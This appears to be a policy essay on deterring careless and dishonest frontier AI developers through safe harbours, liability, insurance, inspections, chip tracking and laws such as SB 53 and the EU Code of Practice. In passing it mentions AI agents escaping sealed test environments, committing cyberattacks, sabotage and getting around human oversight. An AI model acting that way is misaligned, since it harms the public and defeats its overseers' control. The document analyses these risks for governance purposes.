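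Some arithmetic shows why developers might need the protection. Suppose that a company has broken a rule and faces a $1 million fine if it reports the breach. If it stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, and would then pay the same fine plus another $1 million for hiding the breach. Silence costs it $200,000 on average, so it saves $800,000 by saying nothing. In general, with *q* for the chance of getting caught, *F* for the fine and *G* for the extra penalty,

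expected cost of silence = *q* × (*F* + *G*)

A safe harbour that waives the fine makes reporting free, so the company is better off reporting. Without a safe harbour, the extra penalty would have to exceed $9 million to have the same effect.

A waiver of fines may not be enough, because a report can also lead to claims from victims. If the company in the example would owe them $2 million, reporting would cost it that much even with the waiver, while silence would cost a tenth of $4 million, or $400,000. The regulator could protect the company from these claims, but then the victims would pay for the developer's mistake. It would be fairer to keep the claims and raise the penalty for concealment, which in this case would have to exceed $17 million.

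OpenAI's experience may discourage other developers from being open. California sued the company on 16 November even though it had voluntarily reported the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are. A lawyer who read about the case could reasonably advise another developer to publish less.

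But a broad safe harbour could have blocked that lawsuit even if the state is right. It could also protect a company that knowingly took a risk and reported promptly when things went wrong. A pilot who takes a reckless risk may die in the crash, whereas the harm from an AI developer's accident falls mostly on other people. And a defecting developer that believes nobody will ever find out has no reason to use a safe harbour.

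The conditions on aviation's waiver answer most of these objections. The waiver applies only to the FAA's penalties, so passengers can still sue the airline, and it excludes deliberate violations. An AI safe harbour could waive fines for inadvertent incidents that a developer reports on time, but preserve victims' claims and full penalties for recklessness and false reports. Aviation also separates the agency that collects pilots' reports from the one that penalises them. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 and can see the incident reports, so developers who report a mistake to the state are in effect reporting it to the office that can prosecute them.

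As a milder first step, the EU's AI Office could adopt LawAI's suggestion and promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to rely more on monitoring them than on punishing them. The office could do this without new legislation, though the promise can't bind a court. The EU's voluntary code of practice already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

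### Negligence and strict liability

The possibility of being sued by victims can make developers careful before an accident, but how careful depends on the rule courts apply. A *negligence* rule makes a developer pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Suppose a test programme has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 million in damage, and a second layer of containment costing $300,000 would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The layer would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, so a reasonable developer would buy it. Negligence and strict liability both lead to this precaution. Under negligence, a developer would have to pay for an accident only if it had skipped the layer. Under strict liability, the developer would pay either way, so it would buy the layer because it costs less than the expected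 damage it prevents.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how they treat the remaining 1 per cent risk, which amounts to another $500,000 of expected damage. If the programme earns the developer $400,000, under negligence the developer makes $100,000 after paying for the containment and goes ahead. Under strict liability it also has to count the remaining $500,000, so it expects to lose $400,000 and cancels. Society is better off without that programme, because the expected harm and the cost of containment together exceed its value.

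Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done. That is difficult to prove in a field with few settled standards, although a competence standard would help by giving courts something to compare a developer with. Negligence has an advantage for reporting, because a developer that took proper care has less to fear from admitting an accident.

The law professor Gabriel Weil helped design bills in New York and Rhode Island that would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its AI does something that would be a crime or civil wrong if a person did it. The developer would be liable only if no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent. In an article on LawAI's site, Weil and the New Jersey legislator Andrew Macurdy argue that developers have the expertise to reduce these risks and will use it if their own money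 is at stake. Existing criminal law is a poor substitute because, as Fischer and Presta point out, the main American hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when AI agents act on their own.

### Firms that cannot pay

Both kinds of liability are much less effective when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this *judgment-proof problem* in the 1980s.

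Take a firm worth $50 million that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth buying. But the firm can lose only the $50 million it has. One per cent of that is $500,000, and this is the most it will spend, even on a precaution that would remove the whole risk. It would refuse to pay $600,000 to prevent $100 million of expected harm. With *p* for the chance of an accident, *D* for the damage and *A* for the firm's assets,

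most the firm will spend to remove the risk = *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

Courts can't solve this by awarding higher damages. Doubling the award from $10 billion to $20 billion would leave the firm's limit at $500,000, because the firm couldn't pay even the original amount.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a partial exception. A firm that might go bankrupt has a reason to spend more on safety, because it would lose that money in a bankruptcy anyway. But in the example, the firm has only a 1 per cent chance of going bankrupt from an accident, so this makes precautions at most 1 per cent cheaper.

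The problem affects weak developers most, but even the richest could cause more damage than they could pay for. The problem also depends on the firm's own estimate of the risk. A careless developer that puts its chance of an accident at one in 10,000, when the real chance is one in 100, will spend at most $5,000.

### When insurers can make developers safer

An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the developer, charge less for better containment, leave the developer to pay part of any loss, or refuse cover. These measures can help counter *moral hazard*, which arises because a developer that expects an insurer to pay has less reason to be careful.

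Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance can improve safety only if firms would otherwise be less careful than they should be and insurers can detect and correct the problem. Trout expects the largest benefit for rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, since those people can't put pressure on the firm by refusing to buy a product they know is unsafe. One of Trout's examples from December 2025, a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, now seems less hypothetical.

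Frontier AI has several of the problems that Trout looks for. Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they race for market share, their rivals benefit from the safety research they pay for, and many founders are overconfident. But Trout does not expect insurers to correct these problems without government intervention. Insurers can underprice risks to win customers, reward superficial compliance, or even encourage policyholders to hide information, which would undermine the reporting rules.

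Trout proposes a narrow government mandate requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because that would mostly move money between the company's own accounts. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

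American nuclear power already has a shared liability scheme. Each plant's owner must buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The owners already share an interest in how the worst-run plant operates, and the scheme gives them a direct financial stake in it too. A similar scheme would do the same for AI developers.

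### Why insurers cannot cover intended harm

Insurers will cover a developer for accidents but not for harm it means to cause, so, as Trout writes, they "will never replace the police". They set premiums by estimating how likely a loss is, and a policyholder who can choose to cause the loss can make it certain. If insurers covered deliberate harm, a company could insure itself for $1 billion against an attack it had already planned.

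A developer that hides a dangerous test result misleads its insurer about the risk, even if it intends no harm. Under ordinary insurance law, the insurer may then be able to refuse to pay, leaving the victims of a dishonest developer worse off than the victims of a careless one. Legislators can prevent this. British law generally makes motor insurers pay an injured person even when the driver misled the insurer, who can then try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for AI would protect victims but make each policy more expensive.

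A malicious outsider can't insure an attack. But the developer whose model the outsider used did not want the attack, and insurance could cover the developer if a court held it liable for weak safeguards, so the insurer would have a reason to test those safeguards before selling the policy.

### Minimum capital, compulsory insurance and small developers

A government can deal with the judgment-proof problem by making firms hold more money or buy insurance. The table shows both options for the firm worth $50 million with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. It assumes that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out and lower the premium when the risk falls.

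| Rule | Most the firm would spend to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| None | $500,000 |
| Hold at least $1 billion in assets | $10 million |
| Insure the first $1 billion of damage | $10.5 million |
| Insure all $10 billion | $100 million |

In the third row, the firm would save a $10 million premium as well as the $500,000 it already stood to lose. In the last row, the premium is twice what the firm is worth, so the firm would have to reduce the risk or give up the work.

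Trout reports that economic theory is mixed on whether capital requirements or insurance works better. Capital requirements may work better when a firm mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when the firm mostly controls how much harm the accident does. AI developers control some of both, since a sealed test environment makes an escape less likely and a fast shutdown limits the damage.

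Critics can object that either rule would shut out small developers, and a capital requirement clearly would. A start-up worth $50 million that has reduced its risk to one in 100,000 imposes only $100,000 of expected damage, but it would fail a $1 billion requirement just like a careless start-up of the same size. With insurance, an insurer could charge the careful start-up $100,000 for full cover and the careless one $100 million.

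Insurance premiums reward a careful start-up only if insurers can tell it apart from a careless one. Insurers have little claims history for frontier AI, but they could use the results of halt and containment drills to compare developers. They would not need a precise probability to see that a developer that stops a runaway program in 20 minutes is a better risk than one that takes nine days.

Texas provides some evidence from another industry. In the early 2000s the state made oil and gas producers post a bond or other financial security against environmental damage. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about one producer in twenty left the industry immediately. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, while the largest producers' output did not change.

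The Texas rule shut out small firms, but disproportionately those doing damage. But Texas had decades of experience with leaking wells, and its inspectors could see who was pumping oil. A foreign AI developer that lets anyone download its model may have no assets or insurance that courts in the victims' country can reach.

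## Adding safeguards against developers who cheat

Drills, incident reports and insurance all depend on the developer being honest. A developer can pass every halt drill in the environment it shows examiners while doing its riskiest work in another. It can also report small accidents and hide a large one. Inspections, chip tracking and heavier penalties can guard against this, but they burden honest developers too. How much of this protection is worthwhile depends partly on how many breaches are deliberate, which lawyers and political scientists have debated in relation to international treaties since the 1990s.

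### Unable or unwilling

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Its best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and requires members to report how much of certain chemicals they use. Four years later, only about half had reported fully. Most of the others, a group of experts found, were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, so punishing them would not have produced it.

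Chayes and Chayes recognise that some promises require no such capacity. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions takes laws, inspectors and the cooperation of every power station. Likewise, an AI developer with no safety staff could not notice an escaping agent within 15 minutes, but it can obey an order not to publish a model, so incompetence is a poor excuse for publishing it anyway.

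Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose what to promise, so a good compliance record may only mean that they promised little. They imagine a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others. The official concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

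They measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each threatens to stop cooperating for a while if the other cheats. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but with the numbers they chose, even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

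The two sides read the same treaties differently. Downs and colleagues cite economists who think the Montreal Protocol mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. They contrast it with the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an ambitious arms agreement with many violations. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to explain as confusion. Their American example, two aircraft carriers that exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, is weaker because the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection. That looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

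Lack of capacity does not explain every treaty's compliance record either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and gave its members enough time, yet the more capable governments did not comply better. Treaty records probably cannot settle the general question because, as Simmons points out, states do not join treaties at random. This makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from states' reasons for signing it.

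### What each side predicts for AI

If Chayes and Chayes are right, most developers that break AI rules will be unsure what the rules require or unable to follow them. The accidents of 2026 fit this fairly well, as does the dispute over whether fine-tuning turns a retailer into a frontier developer. In that case, the rule-maker should write clearer definitions, help weak developers with testing and give them time to comply.

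Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with today's laws but would not find it very reassuring. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish documents, and several of them published safety frameworks before any law required it. Suppose a stricter law required a company to hold back a model for three months and lose $1 billion in sales. If the maximum fine were $1 million, the company would gain by breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught.

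The advice therefore depends on how burdensome the rule is. Help and clear wording suit light duties. A rule-maker who wants to delay releases, limit training or forbid the publication of a model should plan for inspection and serious penalties from the start. Help is still useful under a strict rule. Rechtschaffen (2000), a review of American environmental law, finds that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions and recommends assistance alongside them.

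Even perfect compliance may not ensure safety. Chayes and Chayes mention that whale numbers collapsed because the international whaling convention's quotas were too high, even though its members kept to them. A developer could likewise cause harm while faithfully following its own weak safety framework.

### Reactor safety and bomb material

The nuclear industry has one treaty system for countries that might run reactors badly and another for countries that might secretly build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps run both.

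Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its requirements for members include a nuclear regulator, enough trained staff and emergency plans. The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls it an "incentive" convention with a "non-coercive" peer review. About every three years, each country writes a report on its own safety, answers written questions from the others and discusses the report at a meeting. NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, notes that the convention has no verification provisions. Verification matters less here because a country gains little by lying about a dangerous reactor on its own territory.

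The peer review has trouble reaching the countries with the least capacity. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety records that, of 98 members, 13 filed no report for the April 2026 meeting, 11 filed late, 11 did not attend and 33 asked no written questions. The immediate danger was small because none of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, but China, which has dozens of reactors, filed late. A similar peer review for AI would teach willing developers a lot but would rarely expose one that wrote a false report.

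The IAEA applies *safeguards*, a system of accounts and inspections, to bomb material. The accounts are based on the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon if everything else were ready.

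| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

*Timely detection* means noticing that nuclear material is missing before the state can finish a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn the material into weapon components. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than reactor fuel.

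At each plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth from accounts alone, so it also uses seals and surveillance.

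### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year to check the material Iraq had declared. That material was in order, but according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the areas the inspectors saw occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the first team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that. The next team arrived without warning at a military camp and was refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq then admitted to several enrichment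 programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

In the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency acknowledges that its safeguards had worked well for declared material but were poorly equipped to find anything undeclared. In 1997 it approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors information about a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and access to more places. Inspectors also began to use satellite images and test environmental samples for traces of undeclared work.

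The protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 137 countries had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?*, finds little evidence that the agency has ever stopped a diversion in time, and says the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals everywhere. Such evidence would be scarce even if safeguards worked well, because a state that expects to be caught may never try to divert material.

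Inspectors also depend on the host country's consent. In July 2025, after armed attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (IAEA, 2026). The agency insisted that Iran had no right to suspend its obligations, but it could not force Iran to admit inspectors.

### Controlling chips

Advanced chips share some of the properties that make plutonium possible to control: they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a frontier training run needs thousands. The United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad, so a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

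The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. By early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

Chip controls don't distinguish careless developers from careful ones. They may reduce the number of weak developers with dangerous models, which lowers the total risk, but they hold back a Chinese company with excellent safety staff as much as a careless one, and they do nothing about a careless American company. Honest cloud providers have to investigate their customers and wait for licences, and chip makers lose sales. A determined buyer might hide behind an intermediary or obtain smuggled chips, and distillation reduces the number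 of chips it needs. Controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to count.

### Checking training runs

A government that knows where the chips are could also check what they are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's parameters, and it need not reveal them. The developer would declare its training runs and keep records of how it carried them out. Inspectors would then test whether the fingerprints from a random sample of chips match the declared runs.

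To see how large a hidden run would be, suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Then

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

A run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. The chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. An unexplained power supply could therefore reveal a hidden data centre, as it did at Tarmiya.

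Sampling works well when the chips are on a register. If a hidden run uses a share *f* of the registered chips and inspectors examine *n* chips at random,

chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Inspectors who check just 300 of a million registered chips have a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that secretly uses 10,000 of them, assuming that any chip involved would reveal the run. They have no chance if the 10,000 chips were never registered, however many registered chips they examine. Iraq presented the same problem, and it makes tracking chips from the factory as important as reading their logs.

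The computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in ten years. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the same model would need 15,000 chips after eight months and 7,500 after 16. A cheat could also describe a dangerous training run as harmless, or build the dangerous ability with small amounts of later training. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, until eventually they had to inspect thousands of ordinary data centres.

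Honest developers would pay for the logging and worry about inspectors seeing their trade secrets. Careless developers would gain something, because a company with good records can reconstruct an accident. But the logs would record only that a training run took place, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents happened during tests of models that were already trained.

Fingerprints have a simpler domestic use that needs no new chips. A dishonest company might send testers a harmless version of its model and release another. If the testers record the fingerprint of the version they examined, an inspector can check whether it matches the version customers are using. The regulator could also rerun a few of the company's own safety tests without warning. This would make it much harder for the company to hide results it left out of its report. An honest company would only have to give the inspector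 access for a few days.

### Protecting models from theft

A government or company that has agreed not to train a dangerous model could steal one instead. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways attackers might take a model's parameters, or *weights*. It also describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states.

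One useful safeguard is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter uses one byte. Copying it out would take less than 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice.

These measures are among the few that help with both carelessness and theft. An AI agent trying to leave a sealed test environment meets many of the same barriers as a thief, and the alarms may catch both. But the measures offer no protection against a developer whose managers want to break the rules, because those managers control the safeguards. They also cost honest companies money and slow their research, since fewer employees can work directly with the model. A trusted employee might still misuse legitimate access, and a rival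 can still use distillation.

### Employees and false statements

An inspector who visits a developer a few times a year will usually know less than its employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a hidden test may not qualify.

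Suppose that each person who knows about a deception has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 78 per cent if 50 people know and 14 per cent if only five do. A developer who cheats can therefore lower the risk of exposure by telling fewer people, though training and testing a frontier model with only five people is difficult. Colleagues also influence each other, and employees who own company shares may lose a lot of money by reporting a deception.

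Whistleblower protection helps with careless companies too. OpenAI reportedly ignored employees' security concerns before the Hugging Face attack, and a channel to the regulator might have given those employees a hearing. Whistleblower protection burdens an honest company very little beyond the occasional mistaken complaint. It is much less useful in countries where employees cannot safely criticise a company that the government supports.

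Carefully written penalties for false statements can separate dishonesty from error. SB 53 bans misleading the public about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The inept company that trusted its textbook questions would have a defence if a court thought its trust reasonable, while the company that deleted a test result would not. American law has been stricter about company accounts since 2002. Chief executives must certify them personally and face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. A similar certificate for safety tests would give managers a strong reason to ask how the testing was done.

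Penalties for false statements would also give developers a reason to say as little as possible. A company can avoid lying about a test result by never running the test, and its lawyers may replace a clear statement with a vague one that nobody can disprove. The law should therefore require particular tests and a direct answer about each result.

### Whether a race turns honest developers into cheats

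A developer that wants to keep a rule may still break it because it expects its rivals to do the same. The table uses invented numbers to show what one of two rival companies gains under a rule that both delay their most dangerous work. The other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival delays | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 12 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Scholz's factory and its regulator. If neither company can see what the other is doing, both race and end up with a payoff of 4 instead of 10. On this view, competition will defeat any rule built on trust, and honest developers will start to cheat once the stakes are high enough.

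Inspection changes the numbers if it works quickly. Suppose that inspectors discover any cheating halfway through the delay, and the other company then races too. The cheat gets 12 for half the time and 4 for the other half, an average of 8, which is less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping the rule. The company that was deceived gets 2 instead of 0. Delaying now pays whenever a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to delay. In general, if inspectors discover the breach after a fraction *t* of the period,

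gain from cheating = 12*t* + 4(1 − *t*)

This is below 10 as long as *t* is less than three-quarters, so no fine is needed in this example if a rival can respond in time.

The IAEA makes a similar case for its inspections, arguing that distrust between states could itself lead them to seek nuclear weapons. An honest government therefore benefits from inspectors who can show its neighbours that it has nothing to hide. But Iraq's neighbours also received regular reports that its declared material was in order. Inspections that miss hidden sites can persuade the honest side to wait while the other side races. The calculation also assumes that the deceived company can catch up. If a few months' lead in AI lets the cheat improve its models faster and faster, that may be false even when the cheating is detected promptly.

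The United States and China are a long way from such inspections. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

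An incident channel is closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety than to safeguards. It could help two governments that both fear an accident, without either having to admit inspectors to its data centres. Agreements about weapons would need much more. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even with a written agreement, an inspector would find it very hard to tell whether a person had made a decision or only approved the software's recommendation.

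## Checking which actor each current safeguard stops

California, New York, Illinois and the EU already have laws for frontier developers, and the leading companies have published safety policies of their own. Anyone judging these rules can put four questions to each duty:

1. Does it bind the weakest developer able to cause the harm?
2. Does it raise that developer's skill, or only ask for a document?
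3. Does it work if the developer lies?
4. Does it stop a malicious outsider?

A duty's scope and penalties determine whether it binds the weakest developer. The developers that matter here include small companies like Z.ai, whose model can build complete cyberattacks, but not start-ups with harmless models. A duty that a lawyer could fulfil without talking to an engineer probably requires only a document, not technical skill. To check whether the duty still works when a developer lies, a reviewer can try to name the person who would notice a false statement. The duty helps against malicious outsiders if it makes even an honest, competent developer's model harder to steal or abuse.

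An unannounced halt drill improves a developer's skill, and the developer would gain little by lying because the examiner times the halt. But the drill does not stop a criminal with a customer account. A duty can be worth having without meeting all four criteria, as long as other duties cover what it leaves out.

### What SB 53 makes developers write

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. Four concern finding and reducing risk: how the developer defines and tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. Three concern particular dangers, namely theft of unreleased models, safety incidents, and risks from internal use, including models that get around human oversight.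 The other three are technical standards, updates to the framework, and the internal management that puts it into practice.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a developer with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately. Breaking its own framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a developer a reason to promise little more than to "respond appropriately". A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

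Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a new model. The report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A small company could finish this in an afternoon without testing the model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

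Developers may black out trade secrets and security details. They must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years, which would help an investigator who later suspected a lie. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done more to address developers' skill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the legislature dropped: safety and security measures before training starts, the ability to shut a model down completely, yearly outside audits, and penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Lawyers alone could not provide a shutdown capability. Critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to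 open-source development. Their objection has some force, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said after the Hugging Face attack that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

Other legislatures have made similar choices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The nine differ much more on whether outsiders should check the work. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote.

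### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act tells developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter names four systemic risks that a developer must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
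- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The chapter has ten commitments. A developer that signs it promises to write a safety framework, identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, apply safety measures, secure the model against theft, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, assign responsibility for risks within the company, report serious incidents, and keep records.

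Two of these go well beyond SB 53. A signatory must define in advance how much risk it will accept and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level, though a reckless company could set the level high. It must also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and information. The Code asks for qualified evaluators with adequate time and computing power, and normally for independent outside evaluators. The inept company that tested its model with textbook questions would fail this requirement even if its written framework were excellent.

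Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the original signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. Four months of enforcement show little about how often the Office will use its powers, but its investigation of OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack is an early test.

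CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

### What the companies' own thresholds measure

Company policies matter to legislators because they served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. Most of these policies are built around thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

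The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four thresholds. A model crosses the lower of its two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third threshold covers models that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example inside an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that automate the work of leading research teams. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automation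 appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

The table sorts these thresholds along with those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Automated AI research has its own column because it could both help an attacker and lead to a loss of control.

| Company | Misuse | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
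| OpenAI | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

OpenAI's total is high partly because it sets two levels, "high" and "critical", for each danger. If each kind of danger is counted once, there are six for misuse, two for loss of control and three for automated research, so misuse still makes up just over half. Google DeepMind described its two loss-of-control thresholds as exploratory. OpenAI listed abilities such as undermining safeguards and self-replication as research topics but set no thresholds for them. Later revisions of either framework could change these numbers.

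The accidents of 2026 fall largely outside Anthropic's four thresholds. No threshold is specifically about hacking, and breaking into three companies is far from making a global catastrophe more likely. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does include cyberattacks, but Anthropic deals with that definition in separate compliance documents. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework that the law requires, but a promise made only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way.

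A threshold also works only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. In 2024, Anthropic admitted on its page about the policy's history that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It judged the effect on risk to be small. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A less experienced developer would probably find this even harder.

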